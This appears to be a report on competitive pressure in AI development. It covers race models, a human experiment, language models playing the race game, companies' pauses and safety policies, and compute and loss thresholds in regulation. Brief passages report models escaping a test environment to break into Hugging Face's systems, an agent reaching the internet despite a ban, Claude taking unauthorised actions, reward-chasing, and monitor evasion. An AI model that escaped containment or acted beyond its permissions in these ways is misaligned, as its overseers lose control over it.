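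Safe development does much better if the prize is so distant that income from current products matters more. If the risk of a setback is small, Han and colleagues find that developers may be too careful and that regulators should encourage them to take more risks. This advice is hard to apply to dangerous AI, because they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. In an extension of the model, a setback also hurts the other competitors, but the calculation still leaves out customers and bystanders.

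AI developers also probably cannot learn by imitation in the way the model requires. A population of 100 developers that race repeatedly would see many setbacks as well as successes. An industry with a handful of leading companies might see no setbacks before a serious one. In that case, the companies would copy the unsafe strategy even if the risk were high enough for the developers in the model to avoid it.

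Copying limits how far A can get ahead. If B drops its review 100 days after A did, A keeps a lead of just under five days, and if B waits a year, the lead is about 17 days. Once B has copied A, both companies move at the same speed and the lead stops growing, unless being ahead makes A faster for some other reason. But both now release models without review, and neither can restore its review alone without falling behind, so the loss of safety can long outlast the speed advantage that caused it.

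### How people behaved in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned a version of this model into an online game for pairs of people, each playing a company in a technological race. They recruited 471 participants, and their main analysis covers 338. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe got 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

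From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half that for a tie. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% risk.

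The table shows what a player could expect to earn from three simple combinations of strategies, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

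When the maximum risk of a setback is 60% or 90%, always choosing Unsafe is a poor strategy, even against a Safe opponent. But choosing it occasionally is very tempting. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who chooses Unsafe once has a 10% risk of a setback. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, that player wins by half a step and earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

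Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also measured participants' willingness to take risks beforehand, by letting them choose among six gambles, and expected it to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

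The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results, and its members did choose Unsafe more often. It is hard to know whether the lower risk was the reason, because the groups played on different dates and came from different populations. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preferences, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

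After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in an exploratory analysis. The most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's choice in the previous round. When the opponent had chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version of the analysis. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to roughly 65% to 70%. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

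When both players had just chosen Safe, falling behind also seemed to matter, with each step that a player was behind raising their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This finding gave the paper its title, but the evidence for it is thin. The effect is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

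The evidence for copying is stronger, but it also depends on the method. The researchers had planned a different statistical model in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the opponent's last choice has a smaller effect that is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The best predictor is the player's own last choice, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

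Exploratory findings like these need a new experiment to confirm them. A researcher who examines enough possible patterns will find some that pass a significance test by chance. This experiment also cannot establish cause and effect, because each choice depended on everything both players had done before. A new study could pair people with a computer that plays a fixed sequence of choices, which would show whether an Unsafe move provokes another.

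Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that competitive pressure drives unsafe development, but everyone in their experiment had a rival. They varied only the risk, so they cannot say how people would have behaved with less competition or none. The participants also could not give up, and their setbacks harmed nobody else. A company's managers would have far more than £2 at stake, more time to think, and regulators to answer to.

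The experiment also tested the evolutionary approach, which predicted the participants' choices poorly. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent. When its players strongly imitated successful ones, the model predicted that 98% of choices would be Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60%, and only 2% at 90%. The participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both cases. The model came close to their behaviour only when imitation was very weak and its players often switched strategy at random. People do seem to respond to their rivals, but far less consistently than the theory predicts.

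### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how language models played the game. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors, so this is not an independent test of their work. The researchers used seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several of them small, cheap versions rather than their makers' strongest. Each model played against a copy of itself, and its prompt in each round gave the state of the race and the previous choices. The researchers compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of 340 people.

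The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, and which piece of information best predicted its later choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last choice |
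| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Opponent's last choice |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it hardly responded to its opponent, whereas people's choices depended on the opponent more than on anything else. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which fits the payoffs much better than people's choices did.

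People also varied far more than the copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar sequences of play and found 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A simulation that uses copies of one model to represent a whole industry would therefore miss most of the ways real competitors might differ.

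A change in the prompt could affect a model's choices more than anything else in the game. Telling a model that the executive running its company was at the bold end rather than the cautious end of a six-point scale raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured before the game, were almost unrelated to how they played. If companies ever let AI agents make such decisions, the companies' instructions may matter more than the risks the agents face.

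The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew. But the larger races were less profitable, because more companies shared the same income in each round. If all the companies choose Safe, three earn a third of a unit each per round, four earn nothing, and five lose money. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of lower earnings.

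In these larger races, with no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With a bold executive, the order reversed, to 63% when it was leading or tied and 50% when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises partly because players who often choose Unsafe move faster and so are more likely to be leading. The same problem affects any study of whether being ahead makes real developers careless, because they may have got ahead by being careless.

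It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected earnings only 17% of the time. The stronger models may understand the game much better, but without a similar test nobody can tell whether their Unsafe choices were deliberate gambles.

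## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

A company's decision is harder to interpret than a player's choice of Safe or Unsafe. Its managers may say they were responding to competition, but they may find it more comfortable to blame a rival than to give the real reason. The timing of a product launch may also suggest a response to competition, but a company that launches a week after its rival could have chosen the date months earlier. Without a stated reason or suggestive timing, outsiders can only infer the motive from what the company stood to gain or lose.

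### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements for its own models. To do so, it must confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

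The clause is easiest to justify for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. Polborn makes the same assumption in the theoretical model where the least restrained developer determines the risk for everyone. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's dangerous system does not make another's less dangerous.

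Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, was among the critics of OpenAI's new framework in Fortune (2025). The clause is weak partly because its last condition only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than a rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 10%, OpenAI could go down to 11% and still meet that condition. Only its own judgement about the overall risk would prevent such a steep cut.

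The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competitors to put its safeguards under pressure, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has weakened any of them.

Evidence of actual cuts is less direct. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. People familiar with the tests told the Financial Times that, because of competition, testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Either account could be true, because outsiders do not know how many faults the shorter reviews missed.

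Competition changed OpenAI's plans in December 2025. About two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks, though one of its executives told reporters that the code red was not the reason for the release date. The memo shows how quickly OpenAI reacts to a rival, but the postponed work was on other products, so it is weak evidence about how competition affects safety.

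Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he doesn't do "code reds" (Drew, *Anthropic's CEO Says He Doesn't Do 'Code Reds'*). But in February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety rules with competitors in mind.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the company replaced that system on 24 February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to TIME, Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

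Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason. Semafor quoted one executive telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Later in 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, the company said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped.

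These statements are the most direct evidence that competition led a developer to loosen a safety rule, but they don't rule out other motives. A company might also drop such a promise because it doubts it can build the required safeguards in time, in which case competition would be the more flattering explanation. The timing does little to show the motive. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered the change in a week when Anthropic was also refusing the Pentagon's demand to use its Claude models for "all lawful uses", so the company was willing to resist some kinds of pressure.

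The new conditions fit Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a bigger lead allows more precautions. But a promise that applies only to the leader is weak if several companies are close together, because each can believe that another is ahead.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers cited the commitment Anthropic had dropped in February, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all have the same objection.

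Anthropic withdrew its promise, but it is hard to say whether the company became less careful as a result. Within nine months it had delayed a major training run, though it was no longer obliged to.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down. In July 2026, a group of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives both as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks.

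OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards would also require extra computing power, equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. With a fixed number of chips, that work would slow down by about a sixth, a much larger handicap than the 5% that separated A and B. Heath (2026) pointed out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the 20% does not apply to everything OpenAI does, but is still substantial.

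Anthropic first responded that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later it announced a partial pause of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams had stopped developing new features. Anthropic may have felt obliged to match OpenAI, but it had also found unauthorised actions by its own models, and the timing fits either explanation.

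OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models from 20 September to 1 October. An AI agent that was supposed to be training without internet access had reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI cut off the models' internet access when it resumed training. It later held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

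These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a developer never slows down alone. They count less against the fuller models, in which a developer takes more care when it expects an accident to hurt it. If an AI breaks into another company's systems, its developer can face lawsuits, action by regulators and lost customers, so a company that cared only about its own profits might also have paused. Outsiders would need a case where the developer had less to lose from an accident to show that it would give up part of its lead mainly to protect others.

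Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but ad hoc. Adler wanted changes in pace that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said Anthropic first wanted better security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic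 also began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

Six weeks is a long time in this race. Developer A, which improves 5% faster than B, would need almost two and a half years to build a six-week lead. Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, stopping completely for six weeks would have cut its lead by nearly half.

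But Anthropic did not stop completely. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all work stopped for six weeks, a year at that pace would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old one.

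Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since the company alone knew the original date and will decide when to start. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. It had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, which listed the delay as a risk to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors.

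The prospectus makes it more credible that the delay happened, because a company that misleads investors in such a document can face legal penalties. It is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity after its shares began trading. It does not show how much the delay cost. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but Tech Trenches points out that funds that follow a major share index also had to buy the stock that day. The price alone therefore does not show whether investors liked the delay.

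Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a different doubt in September, when Amodei first called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown would suit a leader, especially if everyone slowed down together and the leader kept its position. A clear leader can also have purely selfish reasons to take more care, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The delay is therefore compatible with both real concern and self-interest, and it would be stronger evidence of concern if Anthropic had been behind.

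Earlier delays got less attention. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it a significant part of its several-month lead. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Anthropic was about to close an investment round that valued it at over $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than feared. Amodei called the decision painful because of market pressure. The delay was short, however, so the case shows little about what Anthropic would have done if the tests had needed three months.

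Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic had held back the original Claude for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. This was the first and longest delay. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the race began anyway. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and its delay gained the public little time.

### The "race to the top"

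Competition can also spread careful practices. Anthropic's chief executive describes this as a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and more fully in the essay's sequel. The idea is that if a company shows that a safety practice is compatible with commercial success, rivals will adopt it to attract staff and customers. They can also use safety methods the company has published. In the terms of Han and colleagues' model, developers would copy the safe strategy because it has a higher payoff than the unsafe one.

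Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce, but Amodei has a stake in the strategy. The blogger thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

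The spread of written safety policies is better documented. GovAI notes that frameworks of the kind Anthropic pioneered served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Laws can outlast the voluntary promises that inspired them, so Anthropic's later retreat did not undo all of that influence. But a rival that once felt pressure to promise a pause has less reason to do so now that Anthropic has declared such promises impractical.

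The clearest recent case of one AI company copying another concerns outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent experts work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too. Given the timing and his stated reason, it is hard to believe that Altman would have made the promise that day without Anthropic's example.

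OpenAI delivered something more limited. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they gave evaluators less access than an employee has. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling commitments it had made under a White House accord, so political pressure may have mattered as well as competition. According to thezvi, Anthropic's arrangements also fell short of the full promise.

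Rivals may copy only partially because recruits and customers notice a promise more easily than they can judge how well a company keeps it. A rival can then win most of the credit with a less demanding version. Careless development has an advantage here, because skipping a test saves time whether or not anyone notices.

Amodei also admits that although a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it is ahead, getting ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi considers this a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic makes others race harder towards AI far beyond human ability while encouraging safety standards that are still far from good enough. Nobody has measured either effect, so the claim that Anthropic's presence has made the industry safer overall rests mainly on judgement.

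### A race whose costs economists have measured

Economists have much better evidence about high-frequency trading, in which firms use computers to buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both track the same index of American shares. When the price changes in one city, the price in the other is briefly out of date, and the first trader to trade at the old price can make a nearly certain profit.

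In 2005, the typical trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). By 2011, faster technology had cut that to 7, so traders had to be quicker to win, but the profit on each trade had hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders who relied on the old route could no longer compete for these profits, and microwave links soon made the new cable too slow as well.

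*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured such races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only successful trades, but the exchange's message records also include attempts that arrived too late, so the economists could identify the losers. In data covering about nine weeks of 2015, they found roughly one race per minute for each of the 100 largest companies' shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). They made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

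Each race was worth very little, but together they worked like a tax of about 0.005% on all trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. If other stock markets are similar, the races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. Other investors pay this through slightly worse prices, and the trading firms spend part of it on getting faster.

Han and colleagues' model predicts that when the winner takes the whole prize, rivals will match even a tiny gain in speed, and the cost will remain after the advantage is gone. This happened in the trading race. Very small gains put less pressure on AI developers, because they can still sell a model released a month late.

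In other ways, an AI race could be worse. A faster cable doesn't help a trader invent the next one, but a better AI model can help its developer build a successor, so a small lead might grow. The traders' spending was largely wasteful because they were competing for profits that already existed. AI development also creates new products and knowledge, so society would lose more by slowing it down. The economists could estimate the cost of the trading race because it consisted of millions of small losses that had already happened. The greatest harm from an AI race might be a single disaster, which would not appear in any record until after it happened.

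## How efficiency gains pass beneath regulatory thresholds

Developer A's small gains would matter less if regulators could spot them. Lawmakers in California and the European Union, however, decide which AI models need special scrutiny mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer with better methods can build a stronger model with the same number of operations, or an equally strong one with fewer. It can therefore move ahead without coming closer to the legal threshold.

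### The thresholds in California and the EU

Compute appeals to lawmakers because the largest training runs have usually produced the most capable models. Developers can also easily estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 25,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million.

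California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI.

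The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above it. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms improve.

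### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it rises about sixfold a year. Measuring this requires a common scale for models that were tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the paper's method, builds such a scale with a statistical technique called item response theory (*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, online explainer). The technique estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, so a model can get a score even if it was tested on only some of the benchmarks. Researchers can then compare how much compute developers needed to reach the same score in different years.

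If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. After t years it will need 10²⁶/6ᵗ operations, which falls below 10²⁵ after about 1.3 years. Reaching 10²⁵ would take 2.1 years if efficiency rose only threefold a year, and one year if it rose tenfold.

The sixfold figure may be too high for the leading developers. Some companies have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When a more efficient company later matches one of their models with far less compute, the comparison overstates how much the best methods have improved.

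Rising efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of capability. The $140 million run would cost about $23 million a year later, which many more companies could afford. They would first have to learn the new methods, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese laboratories can reuse efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven.

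The leader can instead use efficiency gains to get a stronger model from the same compute. Suppose it always trains with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold. After a year of sixfold improvement, its new model would be as capable as one that needed 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations with the old methods. After two years, it would match one that needed 3.2 × 10²⁷. Followers would need less compute to match the leader's earlier models, but the leader would keep advancing without ever training what California calls a frontier model.

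A difference in efficiency can put two equally capable models on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose B's efficiency rises sixfold in a year and A's methods improve 5% faster. A's efficiency then rises 6.56-fold (6 to the power 1.05), so A needs about 9% less compute to train an equally capable model. A might use 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations where B uses 1.05 × 10²⁶. In California, only B's model would count as a frontier model. If the resulting duties slowed B down, the threshold would add to A's lead.

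### What Anthropic disclosed

Powerful models already fall below California's threshold. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Outsiders had generally assumed that Anthropic used much more computation.

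*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. So the models are not below the threshold merely because Anthropic left part of the training out of the count. But the claim covers only "most" of the models, and another user replied that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more.

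A single model above 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer in California, but the company's framework and public reports have to cover only its frontier models. Any similar precautions for its other models are voluntary. The EU's presumption of systemic risk does cover models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish said on the same day that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models. That threshold had already left the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because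 the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

That makes the recommendation more credible, since Anthropic would be asking for a rule that covers more of its own models. But a lower threshold would not solve the problem for long. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, then in about 1.3 years a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations will be as capable as one trained with just under 10²⁶ today. A lower threshold also might not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because SB 53, as signed in 2025, defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other kind of critical incident is one in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

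### Limiting pretraining loss instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on data it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

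A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity, the term in Pachocki's title, expresses loss on another scale. This model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported that on OpenAI's main test data, which comes from the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor AI better.

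If a developer finds a way to reach a loss of 0.76 with a sixth of the operations, it uses less compute, but a limit on loss would still apply because the loss is unchanged. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by thezvi considered loss a much better basis for a limit than compute.

Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's own models, using an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and the Chinese news site IT之家 report the same capability scores.

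| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. This was a large gain, since 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch's public scale. A rule that stopped developers at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

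A limit on loss would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress over nearly three years. Thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although OpenAI had greatly improved its models in other ways. Some of this may be an artefact of OpenAI changing how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, at about the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

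*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws relied on the idea that larger pretraining runs produce better models, just as that approach might be "hitting a wall". Pretraining mattered again in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, according to thezvi. The warning about the laws still holds, though, because a regulator who watches only one stage of training will miss progress in the other.

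Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness, as Mint's *Explained* shows, and proposed limits based on both loss and other measurements. The disagreement with Kaplan is therefore mostly about how much the limits should depend on loss, and how developers would respond if they depended on it heavily.

Kaplan expects developers to adapt. Under a limit on pretraining, a developer could use a smaller base model and more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards instead of doing what people want. IT之家 reports suggestive evidence from Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, on which lower scores are better. The small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and the large Fable 5.2 2.67. However, Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates these results. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single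 AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use a pause in pretraining to look for better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because loss is averaged per token and developers split text into tokens differently. A model with a total loss of 200 on a passage has an average loss of 0.8 if the passage is split into 250 tokens and 1.0 if it is split into 200, although it predicts the passage equally well. Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss for its MAI-2 Base model, 0.819, only because it used the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes would remove the effect of the tokens, but companies would still have to agree on the test data.

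Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability scores would have caught o3. But they are available later than a compute estimate, when the developer already has the finished model and may be using it.

### Gains that leave the model's numbers unchanged

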